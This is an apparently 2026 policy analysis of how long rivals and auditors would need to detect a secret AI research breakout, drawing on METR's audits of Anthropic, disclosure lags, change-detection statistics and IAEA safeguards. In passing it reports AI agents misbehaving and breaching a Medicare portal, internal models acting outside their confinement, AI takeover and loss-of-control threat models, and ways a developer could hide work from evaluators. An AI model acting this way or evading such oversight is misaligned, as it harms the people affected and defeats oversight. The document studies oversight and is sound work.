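Almost all these forecasts describe a developer that goes as fast as it can. A company secretly breaking an agreement would probably go more slowly, since it would have to keep serving customers and hide what its chips were doing. An agreement that stopped research well short of full automation would lengthen the window further, because B would first have to reach full automation. If the same agreement were signed a year later, the window might be only weeks.

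### How large a lead is decisive?

A commercial lead can compound, because a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips to help build the next one. But this loop is slower than the software loop, and a government can order the leading company to stop or to license its technology. A commercial lead among companies under one government therefore need not close the window, though it might if the leading company had grown too powerful to restrain. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate key decision-makers, and that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else.

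Between rival states, the military lead matters most. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest advantage in military research or operations into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. AI could produce such a lead without becoming good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks whose results it can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics, but more slowly at others. Hacking is probably one of the tasks that would improve rapidly, while new aircraft and missiles need physical tests and factories.

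In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They accept that a lag of a few years might come first, but think it would only delay the acceleration. A rival would be unwise to count on those years, because a state that could disable its opponent's data centers and communications might not need new weapons. A government that feared such an attack might strike first, so a leader's belief that time to act is running out could be dangerous even if it were wrong.

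Loss of control differs in that it ends the window for every party, including B, which broke the agreement. B's AI systems could begin to shape their own successors or operate outside its computers while B was still level with its rivals. A would then have to get B to stop, because resuming its own research would not repair the problem and might well add to the danger. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, which may come later. The window closes at the point of no return, possibly before anyone notices. He reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6–12 months.

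The time needed also depends on the existing gap between rivals. The AI Futures Project's August update puts Chinese models about four months behind American ones on the Epoch index, and says the true gap may be larger. Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive, everyone has stopped, and one side then breaks out at a factor of 5. An American company would need eight more months of ordinary progress to have that lead over China, and could make it in about seven weeks. A Chinese developer would need 16 months of progress, which would take a little over three months at the same factor, but it would have trouble reaching that factor with far fewer chips. If two American companies started level, the time needed would fall in between.

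The longest windows depend on a bottleneck that nobody has yet shown to exist, and the shortest depend on a pace that no company has reached. If a breakout begins when AI already does most of the research, planning for a window of two to twelve months seems most reasonable. Leads given in years in the table are years of progress at the old rate, and they assume that rivals started level and made no further progress.

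| Window | What closes it | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 weeks | A one-year lead | The breakout begins at ten times today's pace, which Chan and colleagues' calculation gives about 18 months after full automation |
| 2–3 months | A one-year lead | AI does all the research, but a shortage of chips caps the speed-up factor at 4 to 6 |
| About 6 months | A one-year lead | The factor stays near 2, roughly what METR found at Anthropic |
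| 6–12 months | Loss of control | Christiano's warning proves right |
| About 14 months | A three-year lead | r is 1.5, software efficiency starts out growing tenfold a year, and automation brings no initial jump |
| About 18 months | Superintelligence | The takeoff in *AI 2027* starts from full coding automation and runs at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| 2–10 years | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Software progress stalls until AI also speeds up chip production; the range reflects the upper limits Halstead tried |
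| Several years | A military lead that depends on new weapons | Physical testing and manufacturing hold up new technology, and cyberattacks alone are not decisive |

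## How late does public evidence arrive?

A rival with two to twelve months to respond would start with public evidence, such as the models a company releases, their benchmark scores and the company's safety documents. A foreign government can get this evidence on the same day as a domestic competitor, without breaking any agreement. But most of it reflects work finished weeks or months earlier, and much of it is public only because the company chose to publish it.

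### From internal use to public release

The date a company first uses a model internally matters more for detecting a breakout than the model's launch date. Companies seldom publish the date of first use, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, staff began using an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on April 7, and offered the model only to selected partners for defending software.

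Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that the general public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview 105 days earlier. US export controls then interrupted public access to Fable 5. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, found the model available again on July 2, with new restrictions. In a breakout with a speed-up factor of 5, a 105-day delay would hide about 17 months of ordinary progress.

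Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, covers older models. It gives gaps of about seven months for GPT-4 and ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The starting points in the table differ because companies disclose different things.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
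| GPT-4 | Main training finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form, known as Q*, existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5, the first public model of its class) | 105 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data run to June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | At most about 3 months for the finished model |
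| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Existed by July 15, 2026 | None planned | Open-ended |

The gap may have been shrinking in 2025 because, as Buck thought, competition forced companies to release models soon after testing them. But in 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the US government restricted Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI now blocks internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra until they pass an alignment evaluation, so it presumably knows the exact day internal use begins.

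### Benchmarks measure the previous model's help

A new model's benchmark scores show how good it is, but not much about how far it speeds up research. Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview card that any acceleration visible in that model's scores came from the models that helped build it, and that its own contribution would appear only in its successors.

The first model Anthropic released that was more capable than Mythos Preview was the one behind Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. So for 15 weeks after Mythos Preview came into use inside the company, no public score could have shown its effect on research. The release then added only one data point, and Mythos Preview may have arrived too late to contribute much to the new model.

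Developers can publish results from a model before they release it. In April, two months before outsiders could use anything similar, Anthropic described how Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Rivals learned from this that a much stronger model existed, but not how long it had taken to build or how much of the work AI had done.

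### The dispute over the spring data

Whether progress had sped up by early 2026 was disputed. Anthropic scored its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds many unpublished benchmarks. The company fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model the company took as the turning point. The highest figure came from the latest turning point, which left only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, to define the new slope.

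Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated but denied that AI was the cause. In interviews, its staff attributed the gains to human research. They estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, since research also needs computing power. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. A rival would therefore have had to trust Anthropic's account of what caused the gains.

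Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's public index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. He also distrusted the productivity survey and preferred an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that researchers were about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimated that this would raise the pace of AI progress by only about 20%.

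A reader pointed out that the chart that seemed to show Mythos Preview on trend had only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. The chart was therefore not an independent check, and the opposite readings came partly from the conversion. Todd had already noted that the conversion was probably wrong, though he thought correcting it would bring the model even closer to the trend.

The speed-up factor also depends on which end date is used. Six months of progress in two months is a factor of 3. If the end date is instead June, when the public could use a model of this class, the same progress took four months and the factor is 1.5.

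With more models, observers could eventually tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress, but perhaps too late. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. After four months, the total gain is 10 points whether one model jumps 5 points above the trend and progress then continues at the old rate, or the rate doubles with no jump. After eight months the two cases are 5 points apart, which may still be hard to tell from noise at the frontier, because few benchmarks are difficult enough to measure the best models precisely. A three-month breakout window would have closed five months earlier.

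The June models did little to resolve the dispute. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as evidence against a compounding acceleration. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out and raised the estimated speed-up factor from about 1.7 to 1.9, close to what METR found with internal data. Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

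### What companies report about themselves

A company's own safety documents can reveal more than its benchmark scores, because they draw on staff surveys and unreleased models. Anthropic published its latest risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from all its models, on August 14. The report covered the period to July 15, so its newest information was a month old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

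The interval between reports adds to the delay. The previous report, from February, covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's staff began using the stronger Mythos Preview that month. METR (2026) found in a May review that the February report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about automated research.

Public reports also leave out some of a developer's uncertainty. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. On September 1, Anthropic's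 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described that model's effect on research as "in line with current trends".

In November, 113 days after the period covered by the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was more open than it had to be, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a breakout. But a competitor relying on its public statements would have believed for most of the autumn that its models had not yet crossed the threshold. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers go faster.

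### When a company stops releasing models

Companies release their best models mainly because of competition, and a breakout weakens that incentive. Buck argues that a company whose AI speeds up its research, and which is confident of its lead, would feel less pressure to release anything. It would also have reasons to hold its models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, notes that rivals can use a released model for their own AI research or train their models on its output. Anthropic already worries about this, and Fable 5 has filters that block work on building frontier models. Serving customers also takes up chips that the company could use for experiments.

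B could keep selling its existing models, with occasional small improvements, while using a much stronger one for research. Its revenue would hold up for a while and nothing would look unusual. Released models could then be misleading, as Anthropic's Model 2 shows. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so a rival judging from those two might have concluded that progress had stalled. Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%.

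A long gap between B's launches would look suspicious, but A could hardly abandon an agreement over four months without one, because such gaps can have innocent explanations. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Safety concerns and government restrictions also delayed releases by weeks or months in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes holding back public releases unless the developer also slows internal use and development, because a delay that protects the public from misuse would otherwise make a breakout harder to see.

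Public releases are a still weaker guide to a rival state's AI progress. Buck recalls that the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was much better than most people had expected, including staff at American AI companies. DeepSeek wanted customers to notice its work, but a secret government project would have no customers to attract, so its rivals would have to look for it with satellites, chip records and spies.

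### Money, hiring and gossip

Todd likes revenue as a measure of progress because it is hard to fake. By his count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But most of that acceleration came from fast-growing Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Revenue also measures demand for models already on sale, so a breakout would not affect it until the company released something.

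Spending is more closely tied to research, but it is reported late. Large companies listed in the United States have 40 days after each quarter to file their accounts, so spending from the first week of a quarter may not appear until more than four months later. The accounts also rarely separate chips used for research from chips used for customers. Chip rental prices respond sooner, and Todd found that they had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. More automated research could have caused the rise, but so could ordinary customers using coding agents. Either way, a market-wide price can't show which company is responsible.

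Job advertisements are only days old when they appear, and a company that needs fewer human researchers may post fewer of them. But a company may also post fewer because it is short of money, and one trying to hide a breakout can leave its advertisements up.

Gossip is probably the fastest signal. Buck, who is well connected but works outside the AI companies, estimates that joining one would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is his guess, but the median view of the company staff he asked was similar. Employees also learn a lot about their competitors. Rumours of Q* circulated in November 2023, ten months before o1 appeared, but they gave outsiders little idea of how well it worked. If insiders are 2.5 months ahead and B works at 4 times the ordinary speed, outsiders miss what would ordinarily be ten months of progress. Buck expects gossip to stop in an intelligence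 explosion, when it would matter most.

A whistleblower could shorten the delay to days. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects certain employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. An employee who reveals that the company secretly broke a voluntary pause may not be protected, because the breach need not violate the act and the danger may be hard to show. The few people who know about the secret work would also tend to be those the company trusts most.

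### Accidents and reporting deadlines

Accidents give some idea of how promptly companies disclose bad news. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government learned of it only in September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. If OpenAI first disclosed a June case in October, the public learned of it at least three months after it happened. Companies may spend some of that time discovering what happened.

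Other failures took longer to become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that began in May 2025 and ended in April 2026. The public learned of it from the August 2026 risk report, 15 months after it began and four months after it ended.

Asking a company directly does not always produce evidence. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July, Congressman Greg Casar sent it a list of questions. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) complained that it had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside the sealed environments meant to confine them. A company that had secretly broken an agreement would have much more reason to evade such a question.

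The law sets much shorter deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI varies the deadline for a first report with the harm:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
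- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Neither set of deadlines would reveal a speed-up in research. A company could double its pace of research every two months without an accident and have no incident to report. SB 53 comes closest, because it separately requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer that considers automated research a catastrophic risk might mention the pace of that research in its summary, but the act does not require it to measure the pace. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor or a foreign government would not see them.

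Other duties take effect only when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires a public transparency report before the general release of a new frontier model, and the EU's evaluation and risk assessment requirements apply to models for the European market. New York's RAISE Act, in force from the start of 2027, has the same release-linked requirements as SB 53. If a company stopped releasing models, it would escape most of these duties, and the public would lose its best evidence at the same time.

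## How long do auditors need to find an acceleration?

An auditor inside a company can study unreleased models and question the people who build them, so the auditor should notice a breakout well before the public does. The best test of this so far was in autumn 2026, when METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR in, and an audit of a company secretly breaking an agreement would probably take longer.

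### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

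Brinsa writes that the access went beyond what METR had expected. It covered the scores of unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates show when an advance happened far better than product launch dates do. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from the company's own records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. This method was reasonable for studying a company that wanted an honest answer, but it would have let a company with something to hide leave a model out of the data.

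METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

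Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure would understate its progress.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results). A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this judgment partly on nonpublic evidence, so it deserves somewhat more weight than the benchmark figures alone would justify.

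METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra progress, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

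Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even the full text would not have settled everything. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

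### From the July models to the November finding

On November 5, METR published both this assessment and a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. The gap between August and November is how long an outside finding about existing models took to reach the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | End of the period that Anthropic's August report covers | 0 |
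| August 12 | METR starts work at Anthropic | 28 |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2 | 30 |
| October 29 | METR finishes its work at Anthropic | 106 |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold | 113 |
| November 10 | Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold for dramatic acceleration | 118 |

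Of the 113 days, 28 passed before METR started, 78 went to gathering and analysing data, and 7 passed between the end of that work and publication. Gathering and analysis overlapped, since Anthropic kept supplying data until the end of October. Redaction probably took part of the last week and may have begun earlier. Even if Anthropic had waived its right to redact, the finding might have been public only a few days sooner. A larger team could have worked faster, but some of the evidence, such as the scores of the newest unreleased models, did not exist in August.

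At a speed-up factor of 2, a company makes about seven and a half months of ordinary progress in 113 days. If the delay is counted from October 2025, where METR starts the faster trend, an outsider with inside access took 13 months to confirm the change.

It is also unclear whether a rival would have acted on the finding. METR said only that a crossing was "plausible", and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR used the private version of the August report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A rival considering whether to abandon an agreement would have had to judge whether 1.97 was close enough to 2, knowing that the real figure might easily be 1.5.

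Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company need only expect such progress to meet the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

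A threshold based on a company's expectations can shorten the detection lag, because nobody has to wait for enough scores to establish a trend. But a company's expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than its scores, and Anthropic's redactions included METR's description of the company's forecasts.

METR's review of the previous risk report had taken almost as long with much less access. It appeared on May 8, 10 to 14 weeks after Anthropic published the report in February. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic also monitored internally for signs of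 acceleration, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether the company was right to keep that evidence private.

The most serious objection for detecting a breakout was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's staff had also been using the stronger Mythos Preview for 73 days by the time the review appeared.

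Narrower reviews were not much quicker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and its authors described their work as relatively lightweight. It was published on October 20, 97 days after the period it covers. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists the result under October 22, but the result describes the system as it stood on and before July 21, so it was three months old when published. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to repair the weaknesses, since publishing them sooner would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit them.

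### Telling a faster trend from noise

An auditor has to infer the pace of research from the scores of only a few successive models. One model may score unusually well because it is larger than the last or because its training happened to suit the tests. The earlier trend is also uncertain. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

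New data can change the estimate quickly. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up factor at 1.5 or more only six weeks before METR estimated it at 1.9. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several industry-wide measures of AI ability at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. But few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models for such an analysis, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

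Staff can report a change before it shows up in benchmarks, but their reports are unreliable. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported came from informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. More careful studies have problems too. In METR (2026), developers had to do some of their tasks without AI, and one admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI helps most with such tasks, so the study would have underestimated its effect.

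Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. A monitor receives a series of noisy measurements and tries to raise the alarm as soon as possible after any change in the underlying process, which may come at some unknown time. Waiting for more readings makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In the simplest case, where the average reading shifts once and stays at its new level, the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. This delay is also inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size relative to the noise. A monitor can therefore make false alarms much rarer by accepting a modest extra delay, and can find a large change far sooner than a small one.

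Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises 14 points a year, and an embedded evaluator scores the company's best internal model once a month. The scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the evaluator raises the alarm when a score is 8 points above the old trend. If the pace doubles, the company gains an extra 14 points a year, so the excess takes about seven months on average to reach 8 points. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the extra gain is 126 points a year and the excess reaches 8 points in 23 days.

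Setting the alarm higher or lower changes both the delay and the number of false alarms:

| Alarm level above the old trend | Average time between false alarms | Delay at double pace | Delay at tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | About 6 months | 3.4 months | 12 days |
| 8 points | Just under 4 years | 6.9 months | 23 days |
| 12 points | About 60 years | 10.3 months | 35 days |

At the lowest level, A would receive about two false alarms a year and would soon ignore them or else abandon the agreement without cause. The highest level almost eliminates false alarms, but takes most of a year to detect progress at double pace. The figures in the second column are probably too favourable, because they assume that each month's error is independent of the last. An index that overrates a company's models is likely to overrate its next model too.

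The evaluator can detect a breakout at double pace sooner by averaging the last four monthly scores. Averaging halves the scatter, so an alarm level of 4 points is as reliable as 8 points was for a single score, and the delay falls from seven months to about five. At tenfold pace, averaging takes about 38 days, compared with 23 for the latest score alone, because the average still includes months from before the breakout. The evaluator does not know in advance which pace to expect, so it would have to run both tests and accept more false alarms.

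Monthly scores are too infrequent at the higher speed. If a score came on day 20 of the breakout, the excess would not yet have reached 8 points, and the evaluator would have to wait until day 50 for the next score.

### What a fixed audit lets through

A company can make 8 points of extra progress before an alarm of this kind goes off, whatever its speed, because a faster breakout reaches the alarm level sooner. An audit with a fixed procedure takes the same number of days at any speed, so a faster company makes more progress before it ends. During an 11-week audit, the length of METR's stay, a company working at twice the ordinary pace gains about 6 points. At ten times the ordinary pace, it gains about 30, which is more than two years of ordinary progress.

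Suppose an agreement holds A and B to the old pace, and a lead of one year's ordinary progress (14 points) would be decisive. Suppose also that A will not act until an 11-week audit has confirmed the alarm. When the alarm sounds, B is 8 points ahead and needs 6 more. At double the old pace, B needs another five months to gain them, which leaves A about 11 weeks to respond after the audit. At tenfold pace, B needs only 17 days, and the audit finishes two months after B's lead has become decisive. A three-week review like the one at OpenAI would still finish a few days too late.

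At double pace, waiting for the alarm takes about three quarters of the total time and the audit takes the rest. At tenfold pace the proportions are roughly reversed. A better statistical test is therefore more useful while progress is only moderately fast. Once AI does most of the research, a company and its auditors would gain more from shortening the fixed steps, including the month before work starts and the week before publication. Those steps mattered little in 2026, when Anthropic was moving at about double its former pace, so nobody had much reason to shorten them.

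### Auditors who are already inside

An embedded evaluator avoids some of these delays, because the company has already granted access and the evaluator knows where to find the data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15, two weeks before METR's assessment ended, that the company had begun to give a METR team such access. The team has six people, according to a Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses, though it can still require redactions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR had agreed to before the new arrangement, but it did not use that right and made no redactions.

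Anthropic wants its evaluators to see the information it will not publish, and to report reasoned conclusions about it. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A month's delay may be harmless when the findings concern a weakness that OpenAI needs to repair, but it would use up a third of a three-month breakout window.

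The White House accord that six American companies signed in September also includes a pledge, as Anthropic describes it, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a single audit each year, or with an auditor who examined only its released models. No one enforces the accord, so how much the pledge achieves depends on the terms each company agrees with its auditors.

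How quickly an evaluator could find a breach depends on what the agreement forbids. To show that B had exceeded a speed limit, the evaluator would have to estimate a trend, and METR's team could not agree on one after 11 weeks with a cooperative company. If the agreement instead barred B from using a new model for research until outsiders had tested it, the evaluator would need to know only whether and when staff had started using it. The evaluator could find that out from internal records in a day or two, provided that B had not kept the model out of them.

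Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying commitments about pace is premature. Companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her doubts apply most strongly to a promise to slow down "until it is safe", while the date on which a model went into use is much easier to verify.

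Embedded evaluators also need to be numerous and independent enough to notice a breach. METR used two and a half people to study one question at one company. A team of six can do more, but it also has other risks to assess. METR disclosed that one member of the autumn team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators may likewise lose access if they use weak evidence to accuse a company of breaking an agreement, but waiting for strong evidence may take too long.

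### What a rival would learn

To decide whether to resume its own research, A needs to know whether B has broken the agreement and roughly how fast B is moving. It does not need to know which algorithms B has improved, or most of the other details that Anthropic redacted. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a finding depended on something it could not show. Anthropic also allowed publication of the estimate of roughly double the former pace, although it was about to sell shares to the public. So an evaluator could, in principle, warn A without revealing how B had achieved its progress.

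But under the published arrangements, the evaluators assess risk and publish their findings for everyone, and none of the announced terms obliges them to warn another company within a set number of days. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full assessment. On this view, even the government needs a legal order to see evidence that METR's staff already have, and a competitor has no power to issue one.

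METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which puts it in an unusually good position to detect a breakout by either. But if it learned of a breach at OpenAI while it had staff at Anthropic, it would have to keep quiet unless both companies had agreed otherwise. Holding the secrets of two rivals also makes METR a target for spies. In August it reported that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models earlier in the year and later probed its computer systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

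B could also limit what its evaluators see once a breakout begins. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a breach. But this is one of the most useful checks for an agreement on pacing, because a company secretly racing would have to move chips into capabilities research. If evaluators could report such a refusal at once, rivals would get an early but ambiguous warning. In this case, the public learned of the dropped check from the November assessment, probably more than a month after it happened.

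The evidence is weaker still for a foreign government. China would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgment of an American company without most of the supporting evidence. The United States has no comparable evaluator inside a Chinese developer, so a promise that depended on China's restraint would need other kinds of evidence.

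## What does the record of arms control show about timely warning?

Governments have faced this timing problem before with nuclear weapons. Arms control has a standard called *timely warning*, which requires detecting a violation early enough for others to prevent its result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, bases its inspection schedule on this standard.

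### From conversion time to inspection schedule

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The *timeliness goal* is the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect that material has been removed. The IAEA sets this goal at about the conversion time, so inspectors have to check the material at least that often.

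| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

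Plutonium in used fuel can't be used in a bomb until a chemical plant extracts it, so inspectors can wait three months between checks. Once it is extracted, they need to check it every month. Even monthly checks are too slow for plutonium metal, because a state could turn it into finished bomb parts in ten days and inspectors might not come for another three weeks.

Even where the goal matches the conversion time, detection can take that entire time, leaving no time for a response beyond whatever the state needs to move the material and assemble the bomb.

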